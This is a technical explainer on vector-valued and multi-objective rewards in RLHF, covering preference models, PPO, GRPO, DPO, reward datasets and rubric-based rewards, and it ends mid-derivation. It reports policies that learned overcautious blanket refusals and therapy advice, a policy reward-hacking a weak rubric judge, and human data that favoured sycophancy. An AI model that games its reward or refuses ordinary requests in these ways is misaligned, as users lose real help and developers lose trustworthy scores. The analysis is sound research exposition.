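# Vector-valued rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

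## Background: from one reward to several

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. In the standard form, each response gets a single score. But people want responses to be helpful, harmless, correct and not too long. A vector-valued reward keeps a separate score for each of these objectives.

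Training eventually has to combine the scores for the separate objectives into one update to the model's parameters. If a developer simply adds the scores up before training begins, the vector is equivalent to a single scalar reward. The important step is therefore the one where keeping the objectives separate changes what the model learns, and finding it requires some knowledge of the ordinary pipeline with one reward.

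### From comparisons to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the RLHF pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model based on the scores. In this last step, the language model is called the policy, which means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. RLHF is now one part of a larger stage, post-training, which also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score computed by a check, such as a unit test or a match with a known answer.

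The human data usually consist of comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in OpenAI's early pipeline. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs.

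The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. The reward model is often a copy of the instruction-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.

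That loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward of 2.7 therefore means nothing by itself, because the comparisons determine only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

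### The objective and its optimum

Training that raised the score without limit would push the policy towards text unlike anything the reward model learned from, where its scores are unreliable. The standard objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from a frozen starting model, the reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses from the policy π. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models' distributions match and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty also helps keep the policy's answers varied, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

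This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is the reference distribution with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy produces the higher-reward response about 7.4 times as often as the other when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

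The formula uses a single reward per response, regardless of how that reward was computed. If a developer computes r by adding five separate scores with fixed weights, the optimum is the same as for a reward model that outputs the total directly. Any difference between the two approaches must come from something else, such as the quality of the scores or the way training approaches the optimum. Training has to approach the optimum step by step because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

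### How training moves the policy

The basic tool is the policy gradient. The policy generates a response, called a rollout, and the update raises or lowers the log-probability of its tokens in proportion to the response's score. Using the raw reward makes the updates noisy. If every response scores between 8 and 10, for example, the update pushes all of them up, and only the differences in the size of the push are informative. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score. The result, called the advantage, is positive for rollouts that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the gradient unchanged on average and, if well chosen, makes it much less noisy.

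Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO uses each batch of rollouts for several updates, so it has to limit how far the policy moves on old data. It tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. Once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction set by the sign of the advantage, clipping removes any gain from moving it further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. PPO takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come at each point in the text. In RLHF the critic is often about as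 large as the policy, and a run holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, describes sampling a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in its own experiments) and using the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of response i is

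A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and every token in the response receives the same value. Take four rollouts on a mathematics problem, of which one is right and scores 1 while three are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. GRPO also puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO-based RLHF usually subtracts it from the reward, which keeps the advantage a function of the reward alone.

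Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Put this into the Bradley–Terry model and Z(x) cancels, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. What is left is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of labelled pairs:

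−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair and lowers that of the other, most strongly when the policy's implied reward ranks the two in the wrong order. Standard DPO is told only which response was preferred. If one response was safer and the other more useful, someone has already decided between them before training starts.

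### Helpfulness and harmlessness under one score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was an early large study of what happens when two objectives share one reward. The researchers collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the rejected one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 adversarial ones. The researchers trained a single reward model on both sets and used its score, minus a very small KL penalty, as the reward for PPO.

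The two objectives already conflicted in the reward model. When Bai and colleagues trained it on helpfulness data alone, it did far worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. This means that features which predicted a win in one dataset predicted a loss in the other. Training on both datasets largely solved the problem, especially in larger models. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may in effect classify the request first and then score the reply by the standard that fits. If so, a single score can reflect both standards, provided that the prompt shows which one applies.

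The problem returned when the researchers trained the policy on that score. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. To see why, they plotted the scores separately for adversarial and helpfulness prompts. On adversarial prompts, the policy had already reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while on helpfulness prompts it was still in the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Flatly refusing an adversarial prompt earns a high score and is easier to learn than being helpful. The average reward across both kinds of prompt would have risen throughout training without revealing this imbalance.

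Bai and colleagues attributed much of the problem to their data, so the single score may not explain all of it. Crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from it, so the reward model's training data contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Two separate reward models trained on the same data would have had the same gap. The team's partial remedy was also to change the data, by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, while the form of the reward stayed the same. Objectives also do not always conflict. Adding comparisons of article summaries to the mixture did not worsen large reward models' performance on either task. The case is good evidence that measuring objectives separately reveals things that a total hides, but it does not show whether training on them separately would have produced a better policy.

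### Reward vectors and dominance

A reward vector gives each response a list of scores, one per objective:

**r**(x, y) = (r₁(x, y), …, r_d(x, y)), with d at least 2.

Any two responses scored with single numbers are either tied or ranked, but two scored with vectors may be neither, because one can be better on the first objective and worse on the second. Vectors can still be partially ordered by Pareto dominance, in which one vector dominates another if it is at least as high in every entry and strictly higher in at least one. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) defines the Pareto front of a set of vectors as the members that no other member dominates. A response on the front is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other response in the set improves on it in one objective without being worse in another.

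A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. Response A explains a method in full, which would suit a thief as well as an owner. Response C politely declines. Response B outlines what a locksmith would do and suggests calling one, and D is a muddled attempt at the same thing that leaves in some of the riskier detail. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

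| Response | Helpful | Harmless | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | yes |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | no, B dominates it |

D can be ruled out because B scores higher on both objectives. None of A, B and C dominates another, so dominance can't rank them. Moving from A to B raises harmlessness by 0.35 and lowers helpfulness by 0.45, and the table doesn't show whether that is a good trade. To choose, a developer needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns each vector into one number and so restores a complete ranking. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) notes that designers usually take a weighted sum. In this example, however, no choice of weights ranks B first.

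Dominance can also compare whole policies by their average scores, which can give a different result from comparing single responses. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the front this way. A policy that gives response A half the time and C the other half averages 0.5 on both objectives, so it dominates a policy that always gives B. Whether it is the better policy depends on what the developer cares about, because half of its users get the thief's manual and the other half get a refusal, and neither answer is balanced.

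Each entry in these vectors scores an objective, meaning a quality of the response. An entry could instead score how much a particular person or group likes the response. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate aim, which they call jury pluralism, and observe that the same formal framework covers both. Dominance and scalarisation work the same way, but choosing a rule for combining the scores becomes a question of fairness between people. One option they discuss sorts the individual scores from lowest to highest and gives the most weight to the lowest. A vector of objectives does not solve this fairness problem, because each entry can still be an average over people who disagree. In the Anthropic study, the researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons.

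## How a reward vector is built

The scores in the locked-car example were made up. Real scores come from people who rate responses, models trained on people's choices, AI judges, or checklists and automatic tests. The source of a score determines what one point means, how noisy the score is, and how much it repeats what another score measures. A developer who picks weights without knowing these things can end up with a very different trade-off from the one they intended.

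### Ratings and regression

The most direct way to get a reward vector is to have people rate each response on several attributes. For the *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), contractors rated about 37,000 responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ratings scale better than comparisons, because doubling the number of responses to a prompt doubles the number of ratings but roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare.

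The follow-up, from the chip company Nvidia, is smaller and more careful. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts and asked at least three people to rate each response from 0 to 4. When the three disagreed widely on helpfulness, two more people rated it. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, and in the end they and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations. Their reward model is a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the hidden state at the end of the response into five numbers. Training minimises the squared error between these and the human ratings:

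L = Σ_k (r̂_k(x, y) − r_k)².

RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. It measures how often a model scores the better one higher. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and reached 66.1 per cent with the original HelpSteer data and 88.8 per cent with HelpSteer2. Both versions had five outputs and the same loss, so the gain came from the data. The prompts and responses had also changed, so careful annotation may explain only part of the gain.

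A five-point scale is too coarse to record some differences between responses, however careful the raters are. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct comparisons of the rated responses. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

AI raters remove most of the cost of rating responses. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) sampled four responses to each of 64,000 instructions, about 256,000 in total, from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its prompt included all four responses to an instruction and a written standard for each score, and required reasons for the ratings.

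The team averaged the four ratings before training their reward model, UltraRM, so it still outputs a single score. Even so, collecting separate ratings seemed to help. UltraRM predicted people's preferences in 71.0 per cent of pairs, averaged over four test sets, against 69.9 per cent for a version that used one overall rating from GPT-4. Most of the difference came from a single test set. GPT-4 gave the overall ratings one response at a time but saw four responses side by side when giving the separate ratings. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the gain, rather than the division of quality into parts.

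Developers can also pool datasets that rate different things. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback together, with ten outputs, five for each dataset's attributes. The method they built on it, Directional Preference Alignment, uses only two objectives: helpfulness, the average of UltraFeedback's four specific ratings, and HelpSteer's verbosity. People had rated verbosity only on HelpSteer's responses, which all came from one model, so the verbosity score is an extrapolation on UltraFeedback's far more varied responses.

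Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took pooling furthest, combining 19 objectives from eight datasets. Their model, ArmoRM, starts from an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on comparisons. They froze that model and fitted only a linear layer on top, using ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

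The 19 scores then need weights, and the researchers argue that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites an unsafe answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with mathematics. A small gating network therefore reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights g_k(x) that sum to one, and the final score is

R(x, y) = Σ_k g_k(x) · r_k(x, y),

after a correction for length. The gate learns from ten datasets of ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while everything else stays frozen. Because it sees the prompt and not the response, all responses to one prompt face the same weights. Within a prompt, then, ArmoRM is still a plain weighted sum. Across prompts it isn't. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for looking inside reward models, treats each of the 19 outputs as a direction in the model's hidden space and warns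 that no single direction can stand for the final score, since the mixture changes with the prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, using an average that includes an extra category of older test sets. The single-score model that supplied its frozen base scored 83.6, and a 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 89.3. ArmoRM's result is impressive for a model of its size. Its largest gains over the base were in reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8). We can't tell from this comparison how much the gate adds, because ArmoRM had also learned from many more datasets than its base and the comparison includes no version with fixed weights.

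### One comparison model per objective

Developers who prefer comparisons can collect them separately for each objective. Annotators choose which response is more helpful and which is less harmful, and the developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers. Annotators can then prefer a response for its helpfulness even if they judge it more harmful. Safe RLHF, for example, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

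For ranking responses, it makes little difference whether the labels are ratings or comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label for the same responses. On RewardBench, regression on helpfulness scored 93.0, the plain Bradley–Terry loss scored 91.5, and a version that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the annotators' preference scored 92.7. Starting the comparison model from the regression model gave 93.7, which suggests that the two kinds of label carry partly different information. But RewardBench tests only which response scores higher. When a developer adds objectives together, the size of the scores also matters, and the two methods produce scores of very different sizes.

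### The unit problem

A rating has a unit that people chose, such as one point on a scale from 0 to 4, while a Bradley–Terry score is in log-odds. If two responses' Bradley–Terry scores differ by g, the odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one are e^g to 1. The gap therefore reflects how consistently annotators agreed about an objective, as well as how much the responses differ on it.

Suppose annotators agree 95 per cent of the time about which of two typical responses is shorter, but only 60 per cent of the time about which is more honest. In a well-fitted model, the two responses' scores will differ by ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for brevity and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for honesty. If the brevity and honesty scores are added with equal weights, brevity counts about seven times as much as honesty, only because people found it easier to judge.

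Let q_k be the quality that annotators are trying to judge and a_k their consistency, and suppose that they prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(a_k(q_k(y₁) − q_k(y₂))). The model can then learn only the product a_k·q_k, so a developer who sets a weight of w_k actually gives q_k a weight of w_k·a_k. Random disagreement lowers a_k, which shrinks every difference in learned reward between responses. Regression on ratings doesn't have this problem, because the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average rating, and random disagreement tends to average out.

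Too much agreement is also a problem. If the same kind of response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between winning and losing scores widens, so the size of the scores depends on when training stops. This is more likely with an AI judge that gives the same verdict on every repetition. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best comparison model scored RewardBench responses between −33.5 and 2.65, while their regression models typically stayed within the ratings' 0-to-4 range.

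Bradley–Terry scores also have no fixed zero, since comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. An arbitrary offset in one entry doesn't affect a weighted sum when training compares responses to the same prompt, because every total shifts by the same amount. But it can change which response ranks highest under a rule that takes the lowest entry in the vector or checks an entry against a threshold.

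Equal weights don't mean equal importance under regression either, because some attributes vary more than others. In HelpSteer2, nearly every response was coherent, so ratings of coherence have a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness and for correctness. When Wang, Dong and colleagues needed a single number for training policies, they used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

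Coherence has 24 per cent of the total weight, but much less influence than that suggests. When each weight is multiplied by the spread of the human ratings, the coherence term varies by only about 0.29, compared with 0.83 and 1.02 for the other two. The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, not to express a view of what matters. They also standardised the total before running PPO, which changes the size of the sum but not the balance between its terms. Wang, Lin and colleagues rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 100, but attributes with the same range can still have different spreads.

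One way to handle reward components with different scales is to learn their weights from people's overall preferences. If every value of a component r_k doubles, its fitted weight halves and the product stays the same. ArmoRM uses a gating network, trained on such preferences, to set the weights for each prompt. Because fitted weights also depend on the components' scales, they don't directly rank what people care about.

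### AI judges with one principle each

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF), Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each of 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness. For each pair of responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the better one on each principle. Williams combined the preference models' scores into one reward using fitted weights, then trained policies on it with PPO. The baseline was a single preference model trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels for broader principles from Anthropic's published constitution.

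The preference models predicted the judge's verdicts on single principles much more accurately than models usually predict people's overall choices. Their combined scores also predicted those overall choices better than the baseline did. A set of preference models built on GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than a single one built on Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. Crowdworkers who talked to the Llama-2-7B policies preferred the one trained on separate principles by a large margin. GPT-4-Turbo, used as a judge, also favored training on separate principles, though the advantage shrank as the policies got larger. The trained models are all small and old by now, so the benefit for a current model could be much smaller.

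Williams also tried seven rules for combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and the product. All seven produced policies much better than the baseline, and the differences between these policies were indistinguishable from noise. If keeping the objectives separate had mattered during policy training, the choice of rule should have mattered too. The benefit more likely came earlier, from replacing one vague question with twelve clearer ones, which improved the labels. Williams similarly argues that a weighted sum in theory gains nothing over a single reward but makes that reward easier to specify.

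Separate scores also exposed a flaw in the human data. When Williams fitted the weights to people's choices, the weight on avoiding sycophancy came out negative, meaning people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic response. A single preference model trained on those choices would have learned the same preference without anyone noticing. With separate scores, a developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive. This slightly lowers accuracy on the dataset because the dataset favors sycophantic responses.

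### Rubrics and automatic checks

Principles such as factuality apply to every prompt. A rubric lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain or avoid. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, used language models to write rubrics for about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, based on reference answers. Each rubric has 7 to 20 items. A judge model marks item j as met (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

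r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j.

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single item.

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on several versions of this reward. A fixed list of generic items, the same for every prompt, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In the version with the best overall results, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10, without computing the vector. Compared with a judge that has no rubric, this version raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Much of a rubric's value therefore seems to come from giving the judge specific criteria, and a developer can get that benefit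 with a scalar reward.

Models also wrote much better rubrics when they could see a reference answer. In a further test on HealthBench, those rubrics led to a score of 35.9 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for rubrics from human experts. Rubrics that models wrote without reference answers led to 32.0 per cent, barely above the 31.7 per cent from a judge that compared responses directly with the reference.

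The HealthBench results call for caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, and later work found it easy to fool. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared its marks with those of a panel of three stronger models. It agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of medical items and 75.8 per cent of scientific ones. When they trained a policy against it, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The share of newly gained medical credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 per cent at first to 65 per cent by the end. GPT-4o-mini tended to give full marks for half of a two-part item, infer claims that the response never made, or accept the right topic in place of the right fact. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent and did not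 grow. The GPQA gain is more reliable because GPQA questions have known answers.

Automatic checks avoid these mistakes, but each one tests very little. For example, a check that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds rubric items to penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics. It also reports that using verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than either alone.

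### Finding objectives in the data

All of these methods need somebody to list the objectives first. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) proposes extracting them from ordinary comparisons. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers φ(x, y), its embedding. For each pair, the rejected response's embedding is subtracted from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the mutually perpendicular directions w_k along which these differences vary most. Each direction gives one entry in the reward vector, r_k(x, y) = w_k · φ(x, y). To suit a particular user, a developer fits weights on these entries to that user's choices.

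According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey that covers the method, the first direction follows the majority's preference and others pick up different attributes. But the mathematics guarantees only that the directions are perpendicular and ordered by how much the data vary along them. A direction may not match an idea such as honesty, and the mathematics doesn't determine which end of it is good, so someone has to look at examples and decide what each entry measures.

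Comparisons alone can't determine a unique reward vector. If a person chooses according to the weighted sum w · **r**, then replacing **r** with M**r** and w with (M⁻¹)ᵀw, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the sum and therefore every choice unchanged. Infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well, and requiring the objectives to be orthogonal is just one convention for picking among them.

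In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) assume that people choose by a weighted sum of the reward vector's dimensions, with Bradley–Terry noise, and that the options compared differ along every dimension. The number of comparisons needed to estimate the weights to within an error of ε then grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of objectives. They present this as a way to recover a hidden reward vector, but their proof sketch treats the differences between vector scores as known inputs to a logistic regression. It therefore shows how to learn weights for objectives that somebody can measure, which is much easier than discovering the objectives.

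Extra labels can help resolve the ambiguity. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) record which teacher made each comparison, and the teachers have different priorities. Each entry of the reward vector therefore represents one teacher's preferences rather than a quality of the response. They tested the method on simulated robots and a lunar lander, not on language models. In one task, one teacher wants a running robot to go fast and the other wants it to save energy. The agent first explores without any reward. The method then alternates between collecting comparisons of short clips, fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each teacher, and training six policies with different weights on the learned rewards. After each update to the reward models, it recalculates the rewards for stored experience, which would otherwise be out of date.

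An agent trained with a single reward model for both teachers' answers made almost no progress, as one would expect when the answers contradict each other. An agent that learned a separate reward model for each teacher and maximised their average did no better, because its single policy still had to pursue the mean of two opposed goals. The scoring also favours LEMUR over these two baselines, because it uses the best of LEMUR's six policies for each teacher, while each baseline has only one policy.

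A fairer comparison is with PbMORL, an earlier method that also trains six policies but pools the comparisons into one reward model. LEMUR gave the teachers higher returns. On hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of policies covers, it was clearly ahead in one of four environments and about level in the others. These results are stronger evidence for training several policies than for training several reward models. Most of the teachers were also scripts, for which 260 comparisons each were enough to train adequate policies, and the method still performed reasonably well with up to 15 per cent of the labels wrong. In a small trial with people, two of the researchers gave 200 comparisons each in under half an hour.

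### One model with several heads, or several models

Once the labels exist, a developer can train either one shared model with an output, or head, for each objective, or a separate model for each. The shared model uses less memory, which matters because a standard PPO run already holds four models and a dozen full-sized reward models would add much more. It also scores every objective in a single pass. It can be trained without a single dataset that contains every label, as ArmoRM was, using eight sources.

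The weakness of the shared design is that all the heads use the same hidden state. If the base model doesn't separate length from quality, every head can inherit the mistake. ArmoRM is an extreme case because its base is frozen, so its linear layer can't learn to score a quality that the base doesn't represent, however good the ratings are. Separate models can learn from different annotators and develop different features, and a developer can retrain one without changing the others.

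Williams tested low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to a shared model. With GPT-2, the adapters performed as well as full preference models and needed almost no extra memory during policy training.

There is little evidence that extra heads make a reward model rank responses better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for one trained on all five attributes. With a single output, they also didn't have to choose weights. The difference in scores is small, and RewardBench mostly tests whether a model can pick the better response overall, which a verbosity head isn't meant to do. Fixed pairs of responses also can't show whether several heads are harder for a policy to exploit.

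### Overlap, halo effects and length

Two entries in a reward vector can have different names but measure the same thing. In HelpSteer2, some pairs of entries overlap more than others. The scale for annotator agreement in this table runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Attribute in HelpSteer2 | Mean rating (0–4) | Standard deviation | Agreement between annotators | Correlation with helpfulness |
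|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Correctness accounts for about 89 per cent of the variation in helpfulness (a correlation of about 0.94), and some of the rest must be noise, so for most purposes the two entries can be treated as one. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because nearly all the responses were coherent, which left accuracy as the main difference between more and less helpful answers. In the first HelpSteer dataset, which used responses from a weaker model, the correlation was 0.85.

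A halo effect could produce the same pattern, because people who like a response overall tend to rate it higher on every attribute. The same annotators rated all five attributes, so the data can't distinguish a halo effect from a real connection between correctness and helpfulness. Having different people rate each attribute would help. However, the low correlations for complexity and verbosity show that annotators weren't simply giving all five attributes the same score.

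Length pulls on many objectives at once. HelpSteer2's annotators mostly resisted it, with a correlation of only 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness, down from 0.26 in the first dataset. ArmoRM did not. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of its objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, and because the gate's weights can't be negative, no choice of weights could cancel this. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective:

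r′_k = r_k − λ_k · r_verbosity,

choosing λ_k so that the correlation between r′_k and verbosity was zero on UltraFeedback's responses. The correction is sensible but blunt. Some answers are better because they are longer, and it removes that advantage too. Nor does a zero correlation on one dataset guarantee a zero correlation on the text that a policy writes later in training. Wang, Lin and colleagues dealt with the same pull by never giving verbosity a positive weight, on the grounds that rewarding helpfulness already makes responses longer.

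A redundant objective gives extra weight to what it measures. If a vector has equally weighted entries for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and the first two nearly always agree, then general quality gets two-thirds of the total weight. Similarly, if three rubric items test the same fact, that fact is counted three times. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this by having several models each write a checklist for the same question. The lists are then merged, keeping only the items that most of the models included and removing duplicates. Redundancy can still be useful because the average of two noisy measurements is less noisy than either alone, but the developer should then count the two as one objective when setting weights.

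A missing objective does more damage, because training can make the policy worse on that objective without lowering the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this in the medical run with their stronger judge, where marking errors were relatively rare. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original, untrained policy on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

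The rubrics may help explain this problem. Items that reward a response for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while items that test whether claims are true or that forbid something carried only 8.6 per cent. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The researchers did not test whether adding more negative items would fix the problem, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

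### Choosing the objectives

These results suggest that the number of entries matters less than whether each one adds information. Williams found that accuracy fell as principles were removed, starting with the lowest-weighted, while Nvidia's five attributes did no better than helpfulness alone. This difference makes sense because both were tested against overall judgements from people or benchmarks, and a varied set of principles covers more of what goes into such a judgement than a helpfulness rating plus a near-copy of it.

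How well a model can separate two objectives depends on the responses it learns from as well as on how the objectives are defined. It can learn the difference between honesty and fluency only from examples where one is high and the other low. Cui and colleagues tried to provide this variety by sampling from models of different sizes within the same family, so that one style of writing would appear at several levels of quality. A simple check is to count the pairs of responses that are ranked differently under the two objectives. If there are hardly any, changing the objectives' relative weights will have almost no effect.

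The last choice is how finely to divide quality. Narrow items are easier to judge. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common error, at 33 per cent of cases, was to accept a response that met only one part of a compound item, which is a good reason to split such items. But prompt-specific items differ from one rubric to the next, so a developer can't track an item's average over training or let a user increase its weight. ArmoRM's 19 objectives, by contrast, mean the same thing on every prompt. Grouping items under a few fixed headings is a compromise, and HealthBench already does this for evaluation. Its physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, but it reports the results on five fixed axes.

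## Weighted sums: what they can and cannot express

The simplest way to train on a reward vector is to give each objective a fixed weight and take the weighted sum. A developer can either sum the scores and compute an advantage from the total, or compute a separate advantage for each objective and sum those. With an ordinary baseline, both options produce exactly the same update, even though the second seems to preserve more of the vector.

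### The linear identity

Let r_{i,k} be the score of rollout i on objective k, let w_k be the weight on that objective, and let R_i = Σ_k w_k r_{i,k} be the total. Take the group mean as the baseline, written b_k for objective k and b_R for the total. Then

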